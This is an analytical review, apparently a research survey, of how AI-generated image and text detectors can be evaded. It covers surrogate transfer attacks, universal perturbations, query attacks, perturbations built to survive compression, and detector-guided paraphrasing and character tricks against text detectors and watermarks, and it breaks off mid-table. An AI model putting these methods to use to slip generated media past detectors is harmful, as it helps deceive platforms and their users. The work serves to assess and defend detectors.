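An attack built on a single surrogate detector works nearly as well as one built on the target itself if both detectors belong to the same architecture family. Across families, such attacks often have very little effect, and each of the seven surrogates produced attacks that left at least one target almost unaffected. Some attacks had an intermediate effect, such as those built on the two ResNet detectors and used against Koutlis.

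De Rosa and colleagues also found weak transfer between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors. Within the convolutional family, perturbations transferred well among three detectors that keep the image at full resolution in their first layer, but not from those three to the Wang design, which shrinks the image early. In RAID, however, perturbations computed on the Corvi detector, which also keeps full resolution, defeated the Wang design almost completely. The two studies used different images and attack settings, which may explain the conflict. The architecture family is only a rough guide to whether an attack will transfer.

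The last row of the table shows the leave-one-out test, in which the attacker uses every detector except the target. At 16/255, the attack lowered the AUC of all seven targets to between 0.02 and 0.36. It worked about as well on images from eleven other generators. Averaging weakens the attack somewhat, since Corvi alone was a better surrogate for Wang than all six detectors together, but the attacker no longer has to guess the target's family.

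However, most of the targets closely resembled at least one of the surrogates. The detector whose design differs most from the rest, which judges patches of 9 × 9 pixels, lost 55% of its AUC, compared with 74 to 98% for the other six.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on four detectors at 8/255. Perturbations from single surrogates reduced the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.49. For three surrogates together, the paper gives an average of 0.14 in its text and 0.001 in its results table, and does not explain the difference. Both figures indicate a strong attack, and random resizing during the computation made it stronger. But all four detectors were trained on fakes from the same generator, which probably made transfer easier.

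### Detectors outside the pool

A platform's detector may have no relative among the attacker's surrogates, so the most informative RAID results are those for nine detectors that played no part in building it. Eddoubi and colleagues made four of these themselves, by training simple classifiers on top of existing vision models. At 16/255, these four kept AUCs of 0.65 to 0.75, down from 0.82 to 0.89. The other five were recent detectors with their published parameters:

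| Detector | AUC without attack | AUC on RAID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The researchers do not explain why DDA and OmniAID did so much worse than the others. Sharing training data with the surrogates does not explain it, because the four simple classifiers were trained on the same dataset as four of the surrogates and still held up better than DDA, which was trained on other data.

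In the milder results, the attack may have done no more damage than random noise would. In the control test described earlier, Gaussian noise alone lowered the AUC of Eddoubi and colleagues' seven original detectors by 10 to 16%. Three of the four simple classifiers lost about the same amount, 13 to 15%, on RAID at 16/255. The paper reports no noise control for those classifiers, so this explanation can't be ruled out. Noise is unlikely to explain the much larger losses of 63% for DDA and 81% for OmniAID.

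So an attacker who knows nothing about the target can defeat some detectors and barely affect others. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that no current detector is reliably robust to transferable attacks. The results support this, but they don't show that such an attack would beat any particular private detector.

### What RAID's figures overstate

RAID's AUCs are also lower than an uploader could achieve because its attacks, like those in the white-box tests, alter photographs as well as fakes. In the example of ten AI images and ten photographs with invented scores, the AUC was 0.90. If an attack lowers every AI image's score by 0.34, to a minimum of 0, the AUC falls to 0.65. If the attack also raises every photograph's score by 0.34, to a maximum of 1, the AUC falls to 0.24. In both cases, the detector catches three of the ten AI images at a fixed threshold of 0.50, down from eight. An uploader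 cares about how many fakes are caught at the threshold, which Eddoubi and colleagues report only for a small test of commercial services. For the research detectors under attack, they give only threshold-free measures. An AUC near 0 therefore exaggerates the damage to the ranking of fakes against ordinary photographs, and evasion can be common even when the AUC is moderate.

Whether an attack makes fakes look real or photographs look fake may matter most for CLIP-based detectors. De Rosa and colleagues measured the two separately when they transferred perturbations between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors. Convolutional detectors were vulnerable to fakes altered to look real, while CLIP-based detectors were more vulnerable to photographs altered to look fake, and only when the changes noticeably distorted the picture. Some of the AUC that CLIP-based detectors lost in RAID may therefore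 have come from the altered photographs.

Another limit is that viewers might notice the distortion, though an uploader may not mind some of it. Eddoubi and colleagues do not call their perturbations imperceptible, and at a perturbation size of 32/255 the average structural similarity (SSIM) was only 0.47.

But a better algorithm can make up for a smaller budget. One of RAID's three attacks, CWA, targets weaknesses that the surrogates share. At 8/255 it removed 86% of the held-out detectors' AUC on average, compared with 82% for PGD at 16/255. Mavali and colleagues also found that larger budgets made images look much worse without a proportionate gain in evasion.

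### One perturbation for every image

The transfer attacks above need a new computation for every image. A universal perturbation, such as the pasted square of noise in the 2020 attacks, is a single pattern that works on most images. The attacker finds it by minimizing the detector's average score over a large collection of images. This takes surrogates, training images and expertise, but anyone who gets a copy of the pattern can use it by adding it to a picture.

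Neekhara and colleagues computed such patterns for video, one for each direction of attack. At a budget of 40/255, a pattern computed on one detector fooled the others 20% to 94.5% of the time. Patterns from the best surrogate fooled every other detector at least 75% of the time. The noise was more visible than in their attacks on individual frames, but they describe it as fairly imperceptible at budgets below about 25/255, where success rates could still be high.

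Mavali and colleagues used several surrogates to test universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, at 8/255. The average AUC again differs between their text (0.37) and their results table (0.08). Both figures are well below the 0.49 for attacks that used one surrogate and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

A perturbation that many people share is also easier to defend against than one computed separately for each upload. A defender who collects enough altered images could train the detector on them, so Gilmer and colleagues' point about stable populations of items applies here. Neither study tested how long a universal perturbation would keep working against such a defender.

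### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who has no useful surrogate can query the target repeatedly. If it returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the parameters. For a random direction u and a small step σ,

(f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) / 2σ

approximates how fast the score changes along u. Averaging u multiplied by this number over many random directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can use as in PGD. The Square attack is simpler. It adds noise to randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps each change that lowers the score.

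If the detector returns only "AI" or "real", the attacker has to work from the boundary between the two answers. The HopSkipJump attack starts with a badly degraded copy that already passes, such as a heavily compressed one. It moves the copy back towards the original until the detector is just about to flag it, then tests small random changes to find which way the boundary runs, and repeats. The attacker has a passing image throughout, and extra queries make it look better.

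Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, tested the Square and HopSkipJump attacks on three detectors that classify images from their content alone. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the Square attack raised the share of fakes missed by even the most robust detector from 5% to more than 20%. HopSkipJump produced copies that passed the same detector and looked close to the originals.

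Mavali and colleagues allowed at most 500 queries, and their query attack was among the weakest they tried. Their paper gives its average AUC as 0.65 in one place and 0.74 in another. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a defence based on monitoring queries, a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. *TIGA* (2026), a study of attacks on AI-image detectors, allowed each query attack 1,000 queries.

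It is hard to make that many queries on a system that limits access. Guo and colleagues were limited to 100 queries a day on the web pages of commercial detectors, so 10,000 queries for one image would take 100 days. Neekhara and colleagues argue that a service can block query attacks by limiting queries and withholding raw scores. A platform can reveal even less than a detection service, because it doesn't have to tell uploaders anything. If it uses scores only to order a moderator's queue, the uploader may get no usable answer. If it labels posts publicly, each upload reveals one yes-or-no answer, but thousands of near-identical uploads from one account would be easy to notice.

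### What secrecy protects

Carlini and Farid reject secrecy as a defence, calling it "security through obscurity", and argue that a detector should withstand an attacker who knows its general design. This is a sensible standard for judging a detector, but secrecy can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed. The size of the reduction depends on which details the platform keeps secret and whether the attacker can guess them.

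Keeping a detector's parameters secret may offer little protection if the detector is a small classifier on top of an unchanged public model such as CLIP (the backbone), because anyone can download the backbone. Musso and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. The attacker attaches a small network to the same backbone and trains it to separate real images from fakes, then uses PGD to move an image's features away from those of fakes and towards those of real images. The figures below show how often the attack fooled a CLIP-based detector at 8/255, depending on what the attacker knew. "Augmentation" means random changes, such as blurring and cropping, applied to images during training.

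| What the attacker knows | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything (an ordinary white-box attack) | 100% |
| Backbone, training data and augmentation | 100% |
| Backbone, augmentation and only 200 of the training images | 98.5% |
| Backbone and augmentation, but not the training data | 85% |
| Backbone only | 70% |
| Training data and augmentation, with Swin as the surrogate's backbone | about 56% |

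Hiding the classifier did not help in this experiment, and changing its number of layers made almost no difference. Hiding the training data and augmentation as well reduced the attack's success rate to 70%, which would still let most altered images through.

General image classification provides similar evidence. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that an attack computed on the backbone alone transferred better than a strong query attack. The experiments covered 352 models from 21 families of backbones, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the study. But when Musso and colleagues tried the same simple attack on their CLIP-based detector, it succeeded only 50% of the time. The attack changes the backbone's features as much as possible, and many of those changes probably have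 little to do with whether the image is real. The attacker needs some real and fake images to learn which changes matter, although a couple of hundred may be enough.

Hiding the choice of backbone protects some detectors much more than others. When Musso and colleagues attacked a DINOv2-based detector using a surrogate built on CLIP or Swin, only 8 to 10% of the attacks worked, compared with 56% when the surrogate also used DINOv2. A platform with a DINOv2-based detector would therefore gain a lot from keeping its backbone secret, but it would lose much of that benefit if attackers guessed the backbone, and they have only a few popular ones to try.

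Platforms can make guessing harder by adjusting the backbone's weights during training. Musso and colleagues have not yet tested their attack on such detectors. De Rosa and colleagues used four CLIP-based detectors, two of which had adjusted weights. Perturbations transferred fairly well among the four on average, which suggests that adjusting the weights doesn't remove the problem. But the average doesn't show how well those two resisted perturbations crafted against the others.

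Secrecy can also make repeated attempts less useful. When an attacker uploads different fakes until one passes, the attempts are roughly independent. Attempts that use perturbations transferred from the same surrogate model tend to succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same guess about the detector. If that guess is wrong, altering more images with the same surrogate will not help much. But if the platform's response reveals whether an image passed, a few test uploads for each likely backbone could show which guess is right. The attacker can then do the remaining computation offline, out of the platform's view.

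## Do compression and resizing stop the attack, or help it?

Platforms usually compress uploaded images and shrink large ones. This erases some of the traces that generators leave, so detectors miss more fakes even without an attack. But it also damages adversarial perturbations, so detectors catch some attacked fakes they would otherwise have missed. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how heavy the processing is and whether the attacker prepared for it.

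### What JPEG throws away

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. A coefficient c gives the strength of each pattern. The encoder divides c by a step size q and rounds to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by q again:

c′ = q · round(c / q)

This rounding, called quantization, causes most of the loss. The rounding steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones, because people notice errors in fine detail less. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which common software uses at quality 50, the steps range from 10 to 121. That software halves them at quality 75 and multiplies them by 2.5 at quality 20.

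Suppose a coarse pattern has a coefficient of 43 and a step of 10, and a perturbation adds 8. The original rounds to 40 and the altered version, 51, rounds to 50, so the change survives. In a fine pattern with a coefficient of 3 and a step of 99, adding 8 gives 11, but 3 and 11 both round to 0, so the perturbation disappears. A regular trace of strength 6 left by the generator in that pattern would disappear in the same way.

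An attacker has some control over whether a perturbation survives JPEG compression, even with a fixed budget of 8/255. Changing the brightness of all 64 pixels in a block by 8 levels can alter every coefficient by 8. At quality 50, most of those changes vanish wherever the picture has little fine detail. But if the 64 changes all follow one mid-frequency pattern, they alter that pattern's coefficient by 64. JPEG rounds this coefficient to the nearest multiple of 68, so if it was 0, it becomes 68.

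Shrinking an image works in a similar way. It averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of opposite sign cancel out, while changes of the same sign over a wider area remain.

### Both effects in one experiment

*TIGA* is mainly about a different attack, but some of its results show JPEG compression both stopping an attack and helping it. The study used SimBA to attack a ResNet-50 detector trained on faces from one diffusion model. SimBA queries the detector and keeps small changes that lower the score. Before any post-processing, 79% of the attacked fakes passed as real. Compression cut that to 1% at quality 75 and 2% at quality 30, but at quality 10, 86% passed.

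That last figure reflects the detector's failure on heavily compressed images, attacked or not, because milder compression had already made the perturbation useless. Random noise had the same effect, with 1% of images passing at the weakest noise level and 100% at the strongest.

Demchenko and colleagues found a milder version of this with detectors that measure reconstruction error. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved detection of attacked fakes, but heavier compression reduced it again, and blurring had a similar effect. The attack altered only the fakes, so altered photographs did not add to the measured drop in accuracy.

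Compression can stop an attack if it is strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the evidence the detector uses. The range of compression levels that do both depends on the detector, and an attacker can narrow it.

### Perturbations that survive

The attacker can include post-processing in the calculation. Neekhara and colleagues' method of minimizing the average of f(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t, which improved transfer between video detectors, also does this. At each step, the attacker draws n random transformations and averages their gradients:

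(1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x + δ))

If a transformation shrinks the image, the gradient passes back through the shrinking and pushes neighbouring pixels in the same direction. The other transformations do little to reinforce a fine pattern that works only on the original file, but a coarser pattern that works on most of them is strengthened consistently at every step and comes to dominate the perturbation.

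JPEG compression is hard to include when optimizing the attack because it rounds values. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. The attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, or leave JPEG out and rely on blurring and resizing, which discard much of the same detail.

*Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) took the second approach with face-swap videos and similar fakes. They calculated the attack by averaging over blur, noise, shifts and resizing, then saved the videos with compression that the calculation had not included. The attacker had white-box access to the two target detectors, which were convolutional networks that judge one frame at a time. The table gives the share of frames each detector classified as real.

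| Detector | Attack | Uncompressed | Each frame saved as JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Ordinary | 99.9% | 58.5% |
| XceptionNet | Averaged over transformations | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| MesoNet | Ordinary | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| MesoNet | Averaged over transformations | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Averaging accounts for only part of the improvement in the table, because the perturbations were also larger. On XceptionNet, their average size rose from about 1/255 to 3.3/255. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two attacks at the same size, about 2/255, 75% of frames from the ordinary attack and 85% from the averaged one passed after compression.

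They also tested H.264, a common video compression format. At a very high compression level, 80% of the attacked frames still passed XceptionNet and 90.5% passed MesoNet. The study has no figure for unattacked fakes at that level, so compression alone may account for some of these evasions.

The attack needed many more queries without access to the detector's parameters. Averaging over transformations raised the number of queries per frame from 985 to 2,153. The test videos had roughly 425 frames each, so one video would take more than 900,000 queries. The extra queries raised the success rate after compression from 64% to 84% on XceptionNet but made almost no difference on MesoNet.

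### A simulated upload

The detectors in that study are now old. Mavali and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2024 and revised it in 2026, ran a similar test on four newer image detectors, two of them convolutional and two based on CLIP. They used 1,500 images, half of them real, and computed each perturbation on surrogates at a budget of 8/255. They then processed the images at two levels:

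- Medium processing shrank the image to 75% of its size and saved it as a JPEG at quality 50.
- High processing blurred the image, halved its size, saved it at quality 20 and added noise.

They consider the medium level closest to what social media platforms do, based on earlier work that modelled platforms' processing. They did not upload the images to any platform because terms of service restrict such testing, and a platform can change its compression at any time, which would make the results hard to reproduce.

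The paper's two conflicting sets of figures also cover the processed images. Where two figures appear below, the first is from the main results table and the second is the average of the appendix results for the three datasets. The findings in the paper's introduction match the main table.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Three surrogates | 0.001 / 0.140 | 0.164 / 0.427 | 0.500 / 0.540 |
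| Three surrogates with random resizing | 0.000 / 0.020 | 0.015 / 0.087 | 0.282 / 0.435 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.076 / 0.368 | 0.410 / 0.554 | 0.528 / 0.551 |

The first row shows how much processing reduces detection when there is no attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught 60% of unprocessed fakes, 49% after medium processing and 35% after high processing. They would have caught fewer at the lower false positive rates that automatic action requires.

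In the attacked rows, AUC mostly rises with processing, because processing damages the perturbation more than it damages the evidence the detector uses. The important exception is the attack with random resizing, which resizes the image randomly at each step of the calculation. This is a form of averaging over transformations that takes little compute. After medium processing, AUC against this attack was still below 0.1 in both sets of figures. Its perturbation was also more visible, with an average SSIM of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the same attack without resizing.

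One of the CLIP-based detectors, Ojha, gives a clearer view. Both sets of figures agree on it, and processing alone hardly affects it.

| Attack on the Ojha detector | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| Three surrogates | 0.000 | 0.515 | 0.637 |
| Three surrogates with random resizing | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.479 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.286 | 0.794 | 0.653 |

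Medium processing undid more than half of the damage from the attack that didn't use random resizing, and most of the damage from the universal perturbation. It undid less than a tenth of the damage from the attack that did use random resizing. A detector that works well on compressed content can therefore still fail against a perturbation designed to survive compression.

The results for high processing are harder to interpret and are weaker evidence than the medium results. In the main results table, every attack except the one with random resizing left this detector with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70, including weak ones that had lowered it only to about 0.8 before processing. A PGD attack that the paper reports separately left it at 0.59. Perturbations that differ so much shouldn't have nearly the same effect, so something else in the experiment may have lowered these scores.

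The experiment shows that routine compression is not a dependable defence. But Mavali and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are "effectively unusable under realistic, adverse conditions" is too strong for platforms in general, because altered photographs and similarly trained surrogates exaggerate the damage here, as they did in the transfer tests.

The evidence suggests that an attack can both survive compression and fool an unfamiliar detector, at least when the surrogates are reasonably similar to the target. Eddoubi and colleagues expect that optimizing over transformations would make perturbations transfer less well, but they did not test this. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the video study, reports the opposite. The appendix figures above show the same, with random resizing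 lowering the average AUC from 0.14 to 0.02 before any processing.

### Which detectors compression protects

RAID leaves out post-processing, but Eddoubi and colleagues separately tested how JPEG compression at quality 75 affects their attack. They did not design the perturbations to survive processing, so an attacker who did should do better.

At a budget of 16/255, compression hardly changed the attack's effect on the four convolutional detectors, which lost 55 to 87% of their AUC before compression and 56 to 83% after it. On the three CLIP-based detectors, compression reduced the loss from 87–98% to 45–67%. Larger perturbations survived compression better on the CLIP-based detectors, where the losses after compression were 21 to 49% at 8/255 and 65 to 85% at 32/255. This is as expected from the rounding rule, since a larger change to a coefficient is more likely to move it to a different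 step.

The difference between the two families is surprising. JPEG compression removes high frequencies first, and De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations against convolutional detectors use higher frequencies than those against CLIP-based ones, so compression should have protected the convolutional detectors more.

One possible explanation is that JPEG removed much of the perturbation but also evidence that the convolutional detectors needed. The test can't settle this, because it measured every loss against uncompressed, unattacked images and included no compressed images without an attack. Results from Mavali and colleagues only partly support the explanation. Without an attack, medium processing lowered the AUC of their two convolutional detectors by 0.05 and 0.08. Of their two CLIP-based detectors, Ojha lost 0.02 but the other lost 0.15.

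Shrinking the 256 × 256 images in RAID to 64 × 64 and enlarging them again produced a much wider range of results. One CLIP-based detector lost 98% of its AUC to the attack alone, but only 4% to the attack and resizing combined. The resizing must have removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect without doing much harm itself. Corvi still lost 61%, but this could be due to either the attack or the resizing, because Corvi is designed to preserve fine detail that such shrinking destroys.

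### Changes made while generating the image

An attacker can avoid adding noise by changing how the generator makes the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *TIGA*, from July 2026, describes an attack that shifts the unfinished image at each of 50 steps towards a version that the detector scores as real. The shifts are strongest in the early steps, which set the picture's broad appearance, and the method weakens the finest detail in the shifts. The finished face may differ slightly in features such as hair colour or skin tone, and compression and resizing mostly preserve differences that coarse.

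The advantage was clearest when the images shrank to a quarter of their size. These are the shares of attacked fakes that passed the ResNet-50 detector:

| Attack | Before processing | Shrunk to a quarter | JPEG at quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change during generation | 100% | 78% | 92% |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 87% | 38% | 86% |
| Square, a query attack | 99% | 9% | 87% |
| PGD | 28% | 6% | 31% |

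FGSM's noise survived JPEG compression almost completely, and 87% of its images still passed after being shrunk by half, compared with 92% for the study's new attack. These results do not support the study's claim that its attack is the only one whose effect survives realistic, moderate processing. The new attack's images do look much better. They averaged 20 on BRISQUE, an image-quality measure on which lower is better, while FGSM's averaged 102.

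The experiments covered only faces from one generator, and the target detectors had trained on images from that same generator. Each image took about 1,000 queries to a detector that returned its confidence score, which a platform can withhold. The attack also creates a new picture, so it cannot disguise an existing one. This matters mainly to someone who needs a particular fake to pass, since any plausible face will do for a profile photo.

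### A result to treat with caution

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tried to make the attack resemble an ordinary edit. They confined the perturbation to a strip at the top or bottom of the image, where people put meme captions, covering 22% of the image's height. They optimized it to work after resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortions. They report that 78% of the attacked fakes got past a CLIP-based detector, up from 5.5% without an attack, and that the detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705.

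These figures conflict with the accuracy of 0.885 that the paper reports for the same attack. The dataset had equal numbers of real and generated images, so if the detector missed 78% of the fakes, its accuracy could be at most (1 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.61, even if it classified every real image correctly.

In a second set of results in the paper, for the same detector and strip position, the miss rate is 36%, the AUC is 0.938 and the accuracy is 0.820. These numbers are consistent with one another, but they are also close to the paper's figures for a universal perturbation, so they may describe that attack instead. The safer reading is that a perturbation confined to a strip got about a third of the fakes past the detector.

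The detector may also have been easy to fool. Budhkar and colleagues took its real images from STL-10, whose photographs are only 96 pixels wide, and enlarged them to 224 pixels. Enlarging a photograph blurs it, so the detector could have learned to treat blur as a sign that an image is real. The paper doesn't compare its attack with one that ignores post-processing, so it doesn't show how much optimizing over transformations contributed.

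### From simulation to real platforms

None of these attack studies sent images through a live platform. Eddoubi and colleagues point to two projects that study real sharing conditions without an attack. *TrueFake* tests detectors on recent fakes shared through Facebook, X and Telegram. *QuAD* examines repeated recompression, resizing and cropping, along with near-duplicate images found online. Their data can measure how much evidence sharing destroys, but not how much of an attacker's perturbation would survive.

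Simulations give very different estimates of how much detector performance drops from processing alone, without an attack. Average AUC fell by 0.07 under the medium processing that Mavali and colleagues used and by 0.19 in the harsher REALIS stress test, while the DINOv3 detector described earlier lost very little under moderate changes. A platform would have to measure the loss for its own detector and processing.

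The platform can also choose when to run the detector. It can score the uploaded file before compression weakens the generator's traces, but the perturbation is also intact at that point, and the attacker doesn't need to make it survive any processing. Scoring the compressed copy instead would weaken an attack that wasn't designed to survive compression, but it would also lose some of the generator's traces. The platform could score both versions and flag the image if either score is high. The attacker would then have to fool the detector on both, but the platform would also flag more genuine photographs. If someone saved the picture from another service before uploading it, however, it has already been compressed once, and the platform has no cleaner version to score.

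## Do the image results carry over to detectors of AI-written text?

The image results broadly carry over to text. A text detector also learns a boundary between human and AI writing, an attacker can look for a version of the text on the other side of it, and a version that evades one detector often evades others. The alterations differ because a pixel can change by 1/255 without anyone seeing it, while a reader can see every replaced word. The text also has to keep its meaning and still read well, so the attacker uses ordinary rewriting instead of noise.

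### From pixels to words

The attacker's problem becomes

minimize f(d′), subject to d′ meaning the same as d

where d is the original text and d′ the rewritten one. Software can check exactly whether a pixel has moved by more than 8/255, but it has no exact test for sameness of meaning. Researchers use approximations, usually a similarity score or a rating from another language model, and these can miss factual changes.

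Gradients are also less useful for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the white-box attack that the company GPTZero runs against its own commercial detector. The attack uses the gradient to find the words that affect the score most, and a second language model proposes replacements that fit the context. It looks for replacements that lower the score without making the text much less fluent.

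Text does allow one kind of invisible change, using zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The reader sees the same page, but the detector receives different input. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested both changes on nine detectors, with thresholds that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. Zero-width characters reduced one trained classifier's detection rate from 23% to zero. But a detector that uses average word probability flagged 98% of human texts containing the same characters.

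These tricks are easy to reverse. Deleting the zero-width characters restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to normal performance. Replacing the look-alike letters brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Images have no equivalent fix, because compression that removes a perturbation also discards some of the detector's evidence. An attacker who expects the defender to clean the text has to change the words.

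### How rewording affects each type of detector

FastDetectGPT is a likelihood test, a detector that relies on a language model's word probabilities. Its score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity for words the model might have put in the same places. A high score means that the text keeps choosing words the model finds likely.

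*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark of many detector types, measured the difference using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model is choosing between at each step. Measured with GPT-2 XL, the median perplexity was 26 for human answers to a set of questions and 6 for ChatGPT's. On a second set, it was 25 for people and 10 for a Mistral model. In natural logarithms, those gaps are 1.42 and 0.92 per word.

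If an attacker replaces every fifth word with a synonym that is a tenth as likely, each replacement lowers the log-probability by ln 10, or about 2.3, so the average per word falls by 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46. That closes between a third and a half of the gap, even before counting how each odd word affects the predictability of the words after it.

Shill and Nandi's results fit this. Their synonym attack replaced about 21% of the words in a typical document and reduced the detection rate of Binoculars, another likelihood test, from 74% to 30%. The rate for FastDetectGPT, which used a small model to compute the probabilities, fell from 69% to 22%. No cleaning step can undo the attack, because the defender doesn't know the original words.

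Trained classifiers respond to vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, and swapping a few words leaves most of these unchanged. The two trained classifiers in Shill and Nandi's test fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. A full rewrite changes more of these features, but it helps the attacker only if the new style is less like the AI-written text the classifier was trained on than the old style was.

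Paraphrasing also affects watermarks, although these are provenance marks rather than detectors. In one well-known scheme, KGW, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the generator favours green ones. The test counts the green words, g, in a text of T words and compares the count with chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With γ = 0.5, a 200-word text containing 140 green words has a z of 5.7, far above the 2.3 that corresponds to a 1% false positive rate. Now let a paraphrase leave a quarter of the text intact and replace the rest with words that are green only by chance. The count drops to 35 + 75 = 110 and z to 1.4, so the test misses the text. If the text were four times as long, with the same proportions, z would be 2.8 and the test would still flag it.

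In KGW, the preceding words determine which words are green, so changing one word also disturbs the test for the next. A variant called Unigram avoids this by using the same green words throughout.

### The first paraphrasing attacks

Paraphrasing became the standard attack on text detectors in 2023, when Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs. Adam and colleagues say that DIPPER initially got past GPTZero's detector at a high rate. Krishna's group also proposed a defence called retrieval, in which the company that runs a generator stores all the generator's output. A suspect text counts as AI-written if it closely matches a stored one in meaning, so a paraphrase still matches because it keeps the meaning.

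The defence avoids the weakness of classifiers, but a platform usually can't use it alone because, as Perrone and Romano point out, it requires cooperation from whoever runs the generator. People who run a model on their own computers need not keep any log.

A single pass of DIPPER now has mixed effects. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on paraphrased texts from the RAID benchmark, which is unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name. AUC rose for five of the detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. For Binoculars, AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Detection rates fell further for others, in one case from 41% to 18%.

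Both can be true because DIPPER has a recognizable style of its own. It raised the scores of AI texts that had looked human, which improves the ranking, but it also made the scores more uniform, leaving fewer texts above a strict threshold. Paraphrasing changed the scores of human texts too. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and when Shill and Nandi compared them with paraphrased AI texts, its AUC was 0.81, below the original 0.85.

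### Paraphrasing with a detector as a guide

A paraphraser that ignores the detector can therefore make its text easier to detect. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, avoid this by putting a detector in the loop. They had an ordinary language model rewrite AI text one word-piece at a time. At each step, the model proposes its likeliest continuations, and a guidance detector D scores the text so far with each one added:

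next piece = the candidate v for which D(text so far + v) is lowest

The method needs no gradients or training. The guidance detector serves as the surrogate does in image attacks, because it can differ from the detector the attacker wants to evade. The paraphraser's shortlist keeps the text fluent, much as the budget ε keeps an image close to the original.

They tested the method on eight detectors. For the six that need no watermark, they used 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts. For the other two, they used separately generated watermarked texts. The table gives the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate. The guide was RoBERTa-Large, a classifier that OpenAI trained on output from the old model GPT-2.

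| Detector | No attack | One plain paraphrase | Three plain paraphrases | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| FastDetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 15.5% | 13.1% |
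| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 42.4% | 29.4% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as an average fall of 88% in the detection rate, compared with 30% for a single plain paraphrase. That average gives equal weight to detectors that were already nearly useless. Five of the eight caught less than a third of the AI texts before any attack, including RADAR, which was trained specifically to resist paraphrasing. The result for MAGE is more informative, because MAGE was a working detector and the detector used as the guide was much weaker. The 2020 image attack also succeeded with a poor surrogate.

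Three rounds of plain paraphrasing lowered detection of KGW almost as much as the guided attack did. This makes sense because a classifier trained on GPT-2 output has no information about which words are green. Detection of Unigram fell somewhat more with guidance.

The perplexity figures help explain why the attack transfers to FastDetectGPT and GLTR. The original AI texts averaged 14.9 and the human texts 15.0. A plain paraphrase lowered the AI texts' average to 9.3, making them more predictable and so more machine-like, while the guided paraphrase lowered it only to 14.3. Cheng and colleagues suggest more generally that the attack transfers because good detectors all converge on a similar picture of human writing. Carlini and Farid explain transfer between image detectors in much the same way.

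Guiding the paraphrases seems to reduce their quality only slightly. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the plain paraphrases 4.75 out of 5 on average and the guided ones 4.48, and it gave 87% of the guided ones a 4 or a 5. No human readers rated them. The abstract reports that plain paraphrasing raised FastDetectGPT's detection rate by 15%, but the table shows almost no change. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results for the guided attack.

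### When rewriting makes AI text easier to detect

Someone who simply asks a chatbot to reword a text has no guidance detector, and the results for this kind of rewriting go both ways. Baidya and colleagues took 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two question sets and had a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rewrite them twice. The first pass was light, with varied sentence lengths and a more informal tone. The second was heavy and allowed deliberate imperfections, including minor grammatical errors. Five trained classifiers then scored all the versions. These are the AUCs on one of the question sets:

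| Detector | Original | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
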